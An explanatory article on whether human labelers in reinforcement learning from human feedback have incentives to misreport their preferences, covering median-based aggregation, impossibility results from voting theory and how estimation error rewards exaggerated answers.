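# Truthful preference reporting when labelers' reward parameters must be estimated

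## What labelers report and what the algorithm can see

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially large language models, on people's judgments of their outputs. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes its usual form. People look at pairs of outputs for the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Engineers then fit a reward model, a function that gives any output a score, so that the scores match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Finally, a learning algorithm adjusts the AI system until its outputs earn high scores. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns to each prompt either an output or a probability for each possible output.

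The labelers who make the comparisons often want different things. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual method treats conflicting answers as noise around a shared standard, so fitting the reward model settles the conflict without anyone having decided how. A labeler who expects to lose out has a reason to answer untruthfully to shift the result in their favor. Some ways of combining answers remove that reason, provided the algorithm receives each labeler's preferences exactly. Real algorithms must estimate those preferences from a limited number of noisy answers, which again gives labelers a reason to answer untruthfully. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) formalized this problem in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

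### Rewards and answers

In their model, k labelers each receive a list of n pairs of outputs, fixed before anyone answers. Every output has d known features, which can be thought of as scores for qualities such as brevity or formality. Labeler i puts a weight on each feature, and these weights form the labeler's reward parameter, the vector θᵢ. The labeler's reward for an output is the inner product of θᵢ and the output's feature vector, which is the sum of each weight times the matching feature. A labeler with weights 0.4 on brevity and −0.2 on formality gets a reward of 0.2 from an output that scores 1 on both, and 0 from an output that scores 0 on both.

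The linear form rules out less than it may seem to. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that rewards need only be linear in the chosen features, not in the raw attributes of an output. A preference for medium-length outputs fits the model if squared length is one of the features, though adding features increases d, the number of weights to estimate. In a language model, the features may be the numbers the network produces when its final layer is removed. But training often changes those numbers too, so Halpern and colleagues regard the model with fixed features as a convenient special case.

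Labelers do not answer like machines. The Bradley-Terry-Luce model assumes that the chance of preferring output a to output b rises with the reward difference through the logistic function:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

With no difference in reward, the chance is 50%. A difference of 0.2, as in the example above, gives 55%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Labelers are never asked for their weights, so the algorithm can learn how strongly a labeler feels only from how consistent the answers are. Doubling all of the labeler's weights raises the 55% to 60%. Exaggerating here means answering as if one's preferences had the same direction but greater strength, which makes the answers in the data more consistent.

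### Estimates and confidence sets

The algorithm computes the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) from a labeler's answers, which is the reward parameter under which those answers are most probable. In the simplest case, there is one feature with a true weight of 0.2, and the labeler compares 100 pairs in which one output has exactly one unit more of the feature than the other. On average, the labeler picks the output with more of the feature 55 times. A count of 55 gives an MLE of ln(55/45), or 0.20, which is correct, but a count of 50 gives 0 and a count of 60 gives 0.41. Errors of this size are common because the standard deviation of the count is about five.

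A confidence set bounds the error with a region around the estimate that contains the parameter behind the answers with a stated high probability. For 55 answers out of 100, the usual approximate 95% interval runs from −0.19 to 0.59, which leaves open whether the labeler likes the feature. For 5,500 out of 10,000, a hundred times as many answers, the interval is a tenth as wide, running from 0.16 to 0.24.

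With several features the interval becomes an ellipsoid. Kleine Buening and colleagues include in it every θ whose distance from the MLE is at most about

√((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

up to a constant factor, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. They measure the distance with a matrix, Σ, that averages the feature differences over the pairs the labeler was shown. Where those pairs differed a lot, the ellipsoid is narrow. Where they hardly differed, it is long, because the answers carry little information about that weight. Coverage is the term for how well the comparisons a labeler was shown pin down the value of a given policy to that labeler.

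An algorithm can be pessimistic, meaning that it chooses the policy whose worst-case value over the confidence set is highest. Suppose the estimate is 0.20, the confidence set is the interval from −0.19 to 0.59, and one policy supplies a unit of the feature while another supplies none. The estimate favors the first policy, but that policy's value could be as low as −0.19, while the second's is certain to be 0, so a pessimistic algorithm picks the second.

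None of this tests whether the labeler is honest, because the set surrounds whatever parameter the labeler answered from. A labeler who answers consistently from a false parameter gets a neat ellipsoid around that false parameter.

### What each labeler wants from the policy

Labelers in this model care about the final policy, not the intermediate reward model. A policy's feature vector, z, is the average of the features of its outputs over the prompts it will receive. Labeler i's utility is the inner product of θᵢ and z. Social welfare is the average of all labelers' utilities from the learned policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues take it as the goal, assuming that the labelers represent the population the system should serve.

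They give a small example with two labelers. Labeler 1 has the parameter (1, 0) and cares only about the first feature, while labeler 2 has (0, 1) and cares only about the second. The system can give output a, with features (1/2, 1/2), or output b, with features (3/4, 0). Always choosing a gives each labeler a utility of 1/2, so welfare, the average utility, is 1/2. Always choosing b gives labeler 1 a utility of 3/4 and labeler 2 a utility of 0, so welfare is 3/8. If both report truthfully, an algorithm that maximizes welfare chooses a. If labeler 1 instead pretends to dislike the second feature and reports (1, −1), a appears to be worth 0 to labeler 1 and 1/2 to labeler 2, an average of 1/4, while b still averages 3/8. The algorithm then chooses b, which raises labeler 1's true utility by 1/4 and lowers true welfare by 1/8.

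Welfare is also the reason the algorithm keeps each labeler's answers separate. Halpern and colleagues show that pooled comparisons cannot, in general, identify the output with the higher welfare, because the logistic curve compresses large reward differences. Suppose three labelers have reward differences between two outputs of 1, 1 and −3. Their chances of choosing the first output are 73%, 73% and 5%, which average to 50.3%. The pooled answers slightly favor the first output, although the average reward difference of −1/3 favors the second. Three nearly indifferent labelers, with a difference of 0.013 each, would produce the same 50.3%, and for them the first output is better. Estimating one parameter per labeler removes this ambiguity, and it also gives each labeler a separate way to influence the outcome.

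### What counts as a misreport

A rule is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report, honestly or not. A rule is ε-strategyproof if no labeler can gain more than ε by misreporting. In the example above, labeler 1 gained 1/4, so welfare maximization on reported parameters is not ε-strategyproof for any ε below 1/4. Researchers who train auction rules as neural networks use the term "regret" for the most a participant could gain by misreporting (An and Du, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, 2026).

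Both definitions leave open what counts as a false report when the labeler only picks one output of each pair. Kleine Buening and colleagues define a false report as answers drawn from the Bradley-Terry-Luce model with a parameter the labeler chooses in place of the true θᵢ. A truthful labeler's answers are drawn from the same model with θᵢ. The gain is the difference in expected utility between the two ways of answering. Flipping answers after drawing them does not count as a strategy.

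Their reason is that flipping would blur the line between manipulation and the correction of noise. A labeler who has a 55% chance of preferring output a may happen to answer b. Changing the answer to a brings the record closer to what the labeler wants, and the labeler may gain from a better estimate. It would be odd to define that as a lie, and rules would then fail the definition for reasons unrelated to deceit.

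The distinction is less sharp than this suggests, though. A labeler who answers from a parameter ten times too strong raises the 55% to 88%, and one fifty times too strong raises it to more than 99.9%. That removes almost all the noise, and the definition does count it as a misreport. But the definition does not cover a labeler who chooses answers pair by pair, in a pattern that no single parameter would make likely. A guarantee based on this definition therefore covers only lies that look like another person's honest answers.

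### Three information cases

Kleine Buening and colleagues analyze their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, by considering what it would do with better information than it has. They distinguish three cases from the standpoint of one labeler deciding whether to tell the truth.

| Case | What the algorithm has for this labeler | What it has for the other labelers |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters observed | The exact reported parameter | The exact reported parameters |
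| Own parameter observed, others estimated | The exact reported parameter | Estimates and confidence sets |
| All parameters estimated | An estimate and a confidence set | Estimates and confidence sets |

When the algorithm "observes" a parameter, it receives exactly the vector that the labeler reports, without noise, but the labeler can still report a false one. One can think of noise-free observation as the limit in which each labeler answers infinitely many well-chosen comparisons, so that the confidence set shrinks to a point.

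Much of the theory covers only the case where all parameters are observed. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the same linear rewards and Bradley-Terry-Luce model, but they define strategyproofness for directly reported parameters and explicitly set preference estimation aside. They say their work addresses the structure of aggregation rules, while that of Kleine Buening and colleagues addresses a different layer of the same problem, the robustness of a learning algorithm that works from noisy labels.

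In the mixed case, the algorithm observes one labeler's parameter and has only estimates of everyone else's. Under their assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that truth-telling is still that labeler's best strategy. If that labeler's parameter must also be estimated, truth-telling is in general no longer optimal. The incentive to misreport therefore comes from error in estimating the labeler's own parameter.

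### Strategic labelers and corrupted data

Separate research on robustness also deals with untruthful answers. It usually assumes that an adversary has tampered with some fraction of the data, and tries to learn a good policy anyway. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2025) lets the adversary alter both the answers and the features of the outputs, while other papers allow only flipped answers. This approach does not require the adversary to have a motive, and its guarantees depend on the tampered fraction being small.

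A strategic labeler wants a policy with high utility under the true θᵢ. This makes the labeler more predictable than an adversary, since a strategic labeler has no reason to lie under a rule that makes lying unprofitable. It also means that strategic answers may not be rare, because the labelers in the pool could all be strategic at once, each trying to move the policy in a different direction.

In either case, the number of bad answers is a poor guide to the damage, which depends more on how those answers are targeted. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately corrupted labels and found that between one-sixth and one-third of them had to be wrong before the reward signal halved, in models of 86 million to 2 billion parameters. The standard accuracy measure hardly changed. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which a single labeler, who supplies 1/k of the answers, destroys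 nearly all social welfare under an existing welfare-maximizing algorithm. The labeler claims a strong taste for a feature that nobody, the labeler included, cares about, but which happens to come with the output the labeler slightly prefers. The two results do not contradict each other, because this is a constructed worst case and Wu's figures are measurements.

Two other problems are easy to confuse with strategic answering. One is carelessness, and Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, therefore treat effort and truthfulness as separate parts of a labeler's strategy. The other is manipulation by whoever assigns the work, which a strategyproof rule would not prevent. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, studied a collector who knows people's past judgments and decides who judges which item, while every labeler answers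 truthfully and keeps the same workload. In simulations on recorded hazard ratings of videos, the choice of assignments alone raised a model's scores by 3.6 points or lowered them by 3.5 on a 100-point scale.

Ideological labelers don't need a separate category, because the reward parameter represents whatever a labeler wants from the policy, whether for private or political reasons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) nonetheless lists ideological labelers alongside strategic ones.

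### Where the question came from

The worry that labelers might misreport their preferences entered the RLHF literature through a result about voting. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied standard training that fits one reward function to the pooled answers of people who disagree. They proved that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward function, the learned rewards rank outputs by their Borda count, the average probability that an output beats the alternatives. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity back to a paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking tournament players. Voting theorists have long known that Borda count can reward insincere ballots, and Siththaranjan and colleagues added that labelers can therefore have an incentive to misreport when training AI systems.

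For example, suppose three labelers compare four outputs, A, B, C and D, in all possible pairs. Two of them rank the outputs A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D. If outputs are ranked by the number of comparisons they win, A leads B by 8 to 7. If the third labeler falsely reports preferring C and D to A, but answers truthfully in every comparison involving B, A drops to 6 wins and B comes first.

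Conitzer and colleagues then treat the issue as part of a broader effort to apply social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, to AI alignment. Their example uses ratings from 0 to 10. Two evaluators give a response a 6, and a third thinks it deserves a 3, so honest ratings average 5. By reporting 0 instead, the third evaluator lowers the average to 4, which is closer to 3. If the system uses the median, reporting 0 has no effect, because the median is 6 either way. The evaluator in this example reports a single number, which the system reads without error.

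## Truth-telling when reward parameters are observed

If the algorithm receives each labeler's reward parameter exactly, it makes no estimation error, and any gain from a false report comes from the rule that combines the reports. Labelers can gain from false reports under many natural rules, including the one that maximizes welfare.

### False reports under existing rules

In the earlier example, two labelers had parameters (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the outputs were a, with features (1/2, 1/2), and b, with features (3/4, 0). Labeler 1's false report of (1, −1) made a welfare-maximizing algorithm select b instead of a. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this example to show that Pessimistic Social Welfare, an algorithm by Zhong and colleagues, is not strategyproof.

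Labeler 1 can also get b chosen with other lies. With truthful reports, the two labelers' utilities add up to 1 for a and 3/4 for b. Any claimed weight below −1/2 on the second feature pushes the total for a below 3/4. Labeler 1 can also exaggerate by reporting (3, 0), which gives totals of 2 for a and 2.25 for b. The algorithm could rescale every report to length 1 so that exaggerating has no effect, but labeler 1 could then report (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1 and gives totals of 0.4 for a and 0.45 for b. Labeler 2 can lie too. If labeler 1 reports (1, −1) and labeler 2 reports (−1, 1), both outputs total 0, and without rescaling the outcome depends on who exaggerates more.

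Changing the algorithm's objective does not remove the incentive to misreport. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, maximizes the utility of the worst-off labeler. Suppose labeler 2 now has the parameter (1/2, 1/2). Output a gives both labelers 1/2, while b gives 3/4 to labeler 1 and 3/8 to labeler 2, so the algorithm chooses a. If labeler 1 reports (1, −1), labeler 1's reported utility from a falls to 0. The lowest reported utility for b is still 3/8, so the algorithm chooses b, which labeler 1 prefers.

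This calculation considers only policies that always give the same output. An algorithm that can mix outputs would respond to the same lie by giving b with probability 4/7, which makes both reported utilities 3/7. Labeler 1 would still gain, going from 0.50 to 0.64, and could get 0.75 by reporting (1/2, −1/2). That report makes labeler 1 seem worse off than the other labeler in every mixture, so the algorithm always gives b. This rule favors labelers who seem badly off, whereas welfare maximization favors those who seem to care a great deal.

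Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which a single liar destroys nearly all welfare. For example, suppose ten labelers have the parameter (0.1, 0, 0) and an eleventh has (0, 1, 0). Output a has features of about (0.9999, 0, 0), and output b has about (0, 0.01, 0.99995). Truthful reports give total rewards of 0.9999 for a and 0.01 for b. The eleventh labeler, who gets nothing from a, instead reports (0, 0, 1), claiming to value only the third feature, which no labeler actually values. This raises the reported total for b to 0.99995, just above the total for a, so the algorithm chooses b. The liar gains 0.01, and true welfare falls by 99%. Replacing 0.01 with a small enough number brings the loss arbitrarily close to 100%.

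The construction depends on unequal strengths of preference. The liar reports a parameter ten times as long as anyone else's, so one false report outweighs ten honest ones. Rescaling all reports to length 1 would defeat this particular lie, but it would also discard the information about strength that is needed to maximize welfare.

### The impossibility theorem

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that the conflict between truthfulness and welfare extends beyond these two algorithms. With k labelers, every strategyproof method achieves at most about 1/k of the best attainable welfare in some cases, so with ten labelers it can lose about 90%. Even perfect estimates would not prevent this loss, so more data does not help.

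They derive this from a classic result about elections, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard (1973, *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*) and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently. Suppose voters rank some options, and a rule picks one without using chance. If more than two options can win and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning the same voter always gets their favorite among the options that can win.

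To apply the theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues give each output its own feature, which is 1 for that output and 0 for all others. A labeler's weight on a feature is then the reward for the matching output. They convert each ranking into a parameter by a fixed rule. With four outputs, for example, a labeler's first choice could get a weight of 1, the second 0.99, the third 0.01 and the fourth 0. Any strategyproof training method then gives a strategyproof voting rule in which voters submit rankings, the method is run on the corresponding parameters, and the output it chooses wins. By the theorem, the method must be a dictatorship or have at most two possible outputs.

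Dictatorships and rules with only two possible outputs both do badly in some cases. Suppose labeler 1 of ten is the dictator and ranks output A first and B second, while the other nine rank B first and A last. The dictatorship chooses A, which gives an average utility of 0.1, although B would give 0.999. A rule with only two possible outputs does even worse when everyone ranks those two third and fourth, because the average utility is then at most 0.01, although everyone's favorite would give 1.

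This argument is sound for rules that don't involve chance. A voter comparing two certain outcomes only needs to know which is better, and a ranking contains that information.

### Rules that involve chance

Randomness is hard to avoid in training. A policy may mix outputs, and when labelers' answers are random draws, even a deterministic algorithm gives each labeler a lottery over policies. For randomized methods, Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on a theorem from Gibbard's *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978), which they take to mean that every strategyproof rule is a random choice among dictatorships and rules with two possible winners. They then consider cases in which every labeler has a different first choice but all share a second choice that they value almost as much. A dictatorship never selects this shared output, and a two-winner rule rarely does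 if there are enough outputs. A strategyproof rule therefore achieves only about 1/k of the optimal welfare in these cases.

However, Gibbard's theorem permits every "unilateral" rule, meaning any rule under which only one voter can influence the outcome, and not just dictatorships. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) gives the example of tossing a coin between one voter's top two options. That voter has no reason to lie. In the cases above, the rule selects the shared second choice half the time, which yields slightly more than half of the optimal welfare.

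Suppose the rule first draws a labeler at random and then tosses the coin. If labelers value their top two outputs at about 1 and the rest at about 0, as in the reduction, this rule with 50 labelers always achieves at least 19% of the optimum, compared with the 2% that the theorem allows. These utilities therefore cannot establish the bound for randomized rules, but others can, at least for rules that use only rankings. Suppose each labeler values many outputs at nearly 1, including the shared output, and each of the others is valuable to only one labeler. A unilateral rule has to divide its probability among the ranks, so some rank gets very little. Placing the shared output at that rank reduces welfare to about 1/k of the optimum.

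"Truthful" also has a weaker meaning in the reduction than in the theorems. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) requires that no voter can gain by misreporting under any utilities that fit the voter's ranking, and the 1978 theorem also covers all possible utilities. The reduction fixes a single set of utilities for each ranking, so its voting rule only has to be truthful for those.

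When outcomes are lotteries, whether a voter gains by lying can depend on their utilities as well as their ranking. Lederer's *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* describes a voter who prefers A to B and B to C. A truthful ballot gives each option a one-third chance, while a false one makes B certain. If the voter's utilities for A, B and C are 3, 1 and 0, telling the truth is better, with an expected utility of 4/3 against 1. If they are 3, 2 and 0, lying is better, with 2 against 5/3.

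A rule can therefore be truthful for the utilities in the reduction and still fall outside Gibbard's theorem. Suppose each of ten labelers values their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.94 and 0. The rule draws a labeler at random and selects that person's first, second or third choice with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Any false ranking lowers a labeler's expected utility by at least 0.001. If the rule instead holds a Borda count vote once in every 2,000 times, lying in that vote can raise a labeler's expected utility by at most 0.0005, so honesty remains the best policy even though Borda count alone rewards some lies. But a labeler whose top two outputs were more nearly tied could gain by lying, so the rule does not meet Gibbard's requirement.

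Such exceptions become less important as the top two outputs approach a tie, and in the reduction those outputs are almost tied. Lederer found a similar pattern. Some rules outside Gibbard's class are truthful for voters who like their first choice much more than their second, but when the two are close enough to a tie, no truthful rule can guarantee victory to an option that all voters but one rank first.

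The remaining case is randomized rules that also use the strength of preferences. Lederer cites theorems showing that, under mild additional assumptions, any such rule that is truthful for all utilities is a variant of random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and selects that voter's favorite. Random dictatorship also achieves only about 1/k of the optimum when everyone shares a second choice. Much less is known without those assumptions. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen could prove only that no truthful rule guarantees 94% of the optimum. The 1/k bound probably holds for randomized rules too, but the proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues does not establish it.

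The bound also depends on having many possible outputs. Choosing one of m outputs uniformly at random is strategyproof, and if no utilities are negative, it achieves at least 1/m of the optimal welfare for any number of labelers. For three outputs and utilities scaled from 0 to 1, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found a truthful rule that guarantees more than 66% of the optimal welfare when there are many voters. These guarantees help little for a language model, which has an enormous number of possible outputs, but they could matter when labelers choose among a few candidate policies.

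### The box and the median

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply when there are only two options, and majority vote is then strategyproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the theorem's impossibility result by assuming, in effect, that choosing a policy means making a separate two-way choice for each feature.

The assumption is that the attainable policy feature vectors z fill a box, or hyperrectangle. Each feature then has a lowest and a highest attainable average, and every combination of values within those limits is attained by some policy. The attainable vectors in the impossibility proof do not form a box, because each output there has its own feature and the features of any policy add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another.

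Suppose each feature can range from −1 to 1. A labeler's utility is a sum with one term per feature, and the policy can set each feature separately. The best policy for θ therefore depends only on the sign of each weight, setting a feature to 1 if its weight is positive and to −1 if its weight is negative.

The algorithm takes the median of the labelers' reported weights on each feature and chooses the best policy for the vector of medians. Kleine Buening and colleagues credit the idea to Hervé Moulin, who in 1980 studied votes over options arranged along a line. If every voter has a favorite point and likes options less the farther they are from it on either side, choosing the median of the reported favorites is strategyproof.

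To see why the rule is strategyproof on a box, suppose there is an odd number of labelers and consider one who puts a positive weight on some feature. If the median is positive when this labeler is truthful, the policy sets the feature to 1, which is the best value for the labeler. If the median is negative, more than half of the reported weights are negative, and all of these come from other labelers, so the median stays negative whatever this labeler reports. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a negative weight. A false report therefore cannot improve any single feature for the labeler, and it cannot improve the sum either, because the box allows the policy to set each feature without affecting the others.

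In this example, three labelers report truthfully on two features:

| | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Utility from z = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Labeler 2 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Labeler 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.4 | |

Both medians are positive, so the algorithm chooses the policy with z = (1, 1). Labeler 1 would prefer (1, −1), which would give them a utility of 0.8, but reporting −5 on the second feature leaves its median at 0.4. If the algorithm used averages, the same lie would change the second feature's average from 0.23 to −1.37, and labeler 1 would get the policy they prefer. Labeler 3 can change the policy's first feature, because the other two labelers disagree about it. But reporting −0.3 would turn that feature's median negative and reduce labeler 3's utility from 0.7 to 0.1.

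With an even number of labelers, the median is usually the midpoint of the two middle values, which can give labelers a reason to misreport. If two labelers have weights of 0.2 and −0.3 on a feature, the median is −0.05, and the first labeler can make it positive by reporting 0.4. Always using the lower of the two middle values would remove this incentive, but it would settle ties against the feature.

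When the algorithm observes the weights exactly, the median rule amounts to a majority vote on each feature. A labeler with a weight of 0.01 has as much influence as one with a weight of 10, so labelers gain nothing by exaggerating. But even with exact observation, a strong minority preference loses to a weak majority. If three labelers put weights of 0.9, −0.1 and −0.1 on a feature, the median rule sets the feature to −1 and the average utility is −0.23, while setting it to 1 would give 0.23.

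### What the box demands of real policies

The box assumption is strong because it requires a policy for every combination of high and low feature values. If the features are brevity and completeness, one policy must reach the highest attainable average on both. Since these are averages over prompts, practically every prompt must have an answer that is both as short and as complete as any possible answer to it. The other combinations impose similar requirements, so with ten features, practically every prompt must have a suitable output for each of 1,024 combinations.

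The assumption also conflicts with adding squared length as a feature. If length ranges from 0 to 1, a policy with an average length of 1 must always give outputs of length 1, so its average squared length is also 1. No policy can have both the highest average length and the lowest average squared length, so the attainable vectors cannot fill a box.

Without a box, a labeler can gain by lying under the median rule. Suppose outputs a and b again have features (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0), and three labelers have the parameters (1, 0.4), (0.5, 0.1) and (0.6, 1). The medians are 0.6 and 0.4, so a is worth 0.50, b is worth 0.45, and the algorithm chooses a. Labeler 1 slightly prefers b, valuing it at 0.75 and a at 0.70. By reporting (1, 0), labeler 1 lowers the second median to 0.1. The value of a falls to 0.35 and the algorithm chooses b. Labeler 1 benefits from hiding their preference for the second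 feature because getting more of it here means getting less of the first.

Truthful rules exist for some sets that are not boxes. Barberà, Massó and Neme (2000), in *Voting by Committees Under Constraints*, studied votes on which objects to include in a set when some combinations are not available. Their voters can have additive preferences, which correspond to the linear utilities here if each feature is either on or off. In a strategyproof rule, each object still has its own groups of decisive voters, but the groups for different objects must be linked in ways that depend on the available combinations. For continuous options, Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof voting on Compact Ranges*, found that the strategyproof rules for voters with a generalized form of Moulin's single-peaked preferences are generalized medians that satisfy an extra condition. In both cases, the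 designer must know the shape of the attainable set and fit the rule to it. Two other ways around the impossibility are to vote separately on each query, which does not require a box, and to use payments.

Even on a box, the proof requires the algorithm to maximize only the median reward. RLHF methods often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, as MaxMin-RLHF does, and then the size of the median matters as well as its sign. Suppose three labelers put weights of −0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 on a single feature, and the algorithm maximizes the median times z minus a penalty of z²/2. The best z equals the median. If the middle labeler is truthful, z is 0.2 and that labeler's utility is 0.04. If the same labeler reports a weight of 2, the median rises to 0.9 and the utility to 0.18, so exaggerating benefits the labeler even though the algorithm observes every report exactly.

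## How estimation error rewards exaggeration

When the algorithm observes every weight exactly, the median rule on a box depends only on the signs of the weights, so overstating a weight gains a labeler nothing. When the weights must be estimated, a labeler with a weak weight answers inconsistently, which can produce an estimate with the wrong sign. Answering as if the weight were larger makes that error less likely. This incentive to exaggerate exists even in a rule that takes the median of the MLEs and chooses the best policy for that median, without the confidence sets that the Pessimistic Median of MLEs builds around its estimates.

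### One feature and three labelers

Suppose there is one feature, and the policy can set its average, z, anywhere from −1 to 1. Labelers 1 and 2 have known weights of −1 and 1. Labeler 3 has a true weight of 0.2, which the algorithm has to estimate. The median of the two known weights and this estimate has the same sign as the estimate, so the estimate determines whether z is −1 or 1. Labeler 3 gets 0.2 from z = 1 and −0.2 from z = −1.

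Labeler 3 compares 25 pairs in which one output has one unit more of the feature than the other. A truthful labeler 3 has a 55% chance of picking that output in each pair, which gives an average of about 14 picks in 25. The estimate is positive if the count is 13 or more and negative if it is 12 or less, and the chance of 12 or less is 30.7%. Labeler 3's expected utility from telling the truth is therefore 0.693 × 0.2 − 0.307 × 0.2, or about 0.077.

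If labeler 3 instead answers as if the weight were 3, the chance of picking the output with more of the feature rises to 95% per pair, and the chance of a count of 12 or less falls below one in ten billion. Labeler 3 gets almost the full 0.2, a gain of about 0.12. With 400 comparisons, truthful answers give the wrong sign only 2.3% of the time, and the gain from exaggerating falls to about 0.009.

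### The size of the gain

The same calculation works for any positive weight θ and any number of comparisons n. If truthful answers give the wrong sign with probability e, the labeler's expected utility is θ(1 − e) − θe = θ − 2θe. Exaggerating raises it to almost exactly θ, a gain of about 2θe.

To find e, note that for small θ the logistic function gives a chance of about 1/2 + θ/4 of picking the output with more of the feature. The expected count is then nθ/4 above the halfway mark, and its standard deviation is about √n/2. The halfway mark is therefore θ√n/2 standard deviations below the expected count, which gives

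gain ≈ 2θ · Φ(−θ√n/2)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

| True weight θ | Wrong sign, 25 comparisons | Gain, 25 comparisons | Wrong sign, 400 comparisons | Gain, 400 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 48% | 0.019 | 42% | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 0.080 | 16% | 0.032 |
| 0.2 | 31% | 0.123 | 2.3% | 0.009 |
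| 0.3 | 23% | 0.136 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.106 | below 0.001% | below 0.001 |

Exaggerating gains little for a labeler with a very weak preference, who often gets the wrong policy but loses little from it, or for one with a strong preference, who almost never gets the wrong policy. The gain is largest, at about 0.68/√n, when the preference has a weight of about 1.5/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. That weight is 0.3 with 25 comparisons and 0.015 with 10,000, so more data shifts the incentive to exaggerate toward labelers with weaker preferences.

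For any particular labeler, the gain shrinks very fast as the number of comparisons grows. A labeler with a weight of 0.2 who answers 2,500 comparisons has about a three in ten million chance of having that weight estimated with the wrong sign. But a strategyproofness guarantee has to hold for every possible labeler, and the largest gain only halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. Bringing it below 0.01 takes about 4,600 comparisons per labeler. The general bound that Kleine Buening and colleagues prove for their own algorithm also shrinks as 1/√n. For the plain median, the largest gain actually shrinks at this rate, because for any n there is a weight at which the labeler gains 0.68/√n.

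Typical gains are smaller. If weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average gain is about 2/n, which is 0.08 for 25 comparisons and 0.005 for 400. The example also makes labeler 3 decisive. If there were 100 other labelers, each equally likely to end up on either side, they would split evenly only 8% of the time, and labeler 3's expected gain with 25 comparisons would fall from 0.12 to about 0.01. The gain would still be positive, and exaggerating does not hurt labeler 3 when the others are not evenly split.

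### What the best misreport looks like

Under this rule, a labeler never benefits from reversing the sign of a weight, because doing so makes the unwanted policy more likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues reason similarly about their own algorithm and conclude that a labeler's dominant strategy keeps the true sign of every weight but may exaggerate its size.

They also argue that such inflation cannot reduce social welfare, because it only protects signs from estimation error. In the example above, it raises average utility from 0.026 to 0.067. But it lowers welfare if labeler 2's weight is 0.5 instead of 1. The three weights then add up to −0.3, so z = −1 is better for the group, with an average utility of 0.1 against −0.1 for z = 1. The median of the true weights is still positive. When labeler 3 answers truthfully, estimation error leads to the better policy 31% of the time, for an average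 utility of about −0.04. Exaggeration prevents these errors and lowers the average to −0.1. It also lowers welfare under a pessimistic algorithm. If labeler 3's confidence interval includes 0, the algorithm picks z = 0, which gives everyone a utility of 0, and exaggeration again lowers the average to −0.1. Exaggeration brings the outcome closer to a majority vote on the true signs, which may not maximize welfare.

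With several features, multiplying all the weights by the same number can backfire. Suppose a labeler has weights of 2 and 0.2 and compares 100 pairs. In the first half, one output has one more unit of each feature. In the second half, one output has one more unit of the first feature and one less of the second. The labeler picks the output with more of the first feature 90% of the time in the first half and 86% in the second. The algorithm can learn the sign of the second weight only from this small difference, and it gets the sign wrong about 26% of the time.

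If the labeler triples both weights, to 6 and 0.6, then about three times in four they pick the output with more of the first feature in all 100 pairs. In that case, the answers contain no information about the sign of the second weight. Answering as if both weights were 2 works much better. The two rates become 98% and 50%, and the algorithm almost always gets both signs right. The labeler gains here by overstating the weak preference relative to the strong one, so that the strong one no longer determines nearly every answer.

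### A single labeler

Exaggerating can help a labeler even without a conflict of interest. If labeler 3 is the only labeler, the median is labeler 3's own estimate, and all the numbers stay the same. Truthful answers to 25 comparisons give an expected utility of 0.077, and exaggerated ones give 0.2. Although the algorithm and the labeler have the same objective, exaggeration helps because sharper answers carry more information about the direction of the preference.

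A better estimator would not solve the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that every algorithm in their setting has a worst-case welfare loss of at least order √(d/n), where d is the number of features. With one labeler, welfare is that labeler's utility, so a truthful labeler bears the entire loss.

In the one-feature example, no rule that responds to a labeler's answers is exactly strategyproof. If everyone else's data is fixed, the average z that a rule produces depends only on the parameter the labeler answers from. All labelers with positive weights want this average to be as high as possible. If two positive parameters led to different averages, a labeler whose parameter gave the lower one would gain by answering from the other parameter. A strategyproof rule must therefore give the same average for every positive parameter. But with a fixed number of comparisons, the average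 is a polynomial in the chance of picking the output with more of the feature. A polynomial that is constant over an interval is constant everywhere, so the rule must ignore the labeler's answers. This problem doesn't arise when parameters are observed exactly, because the policy can jump from −1 to 1 as the weight crosses 0.

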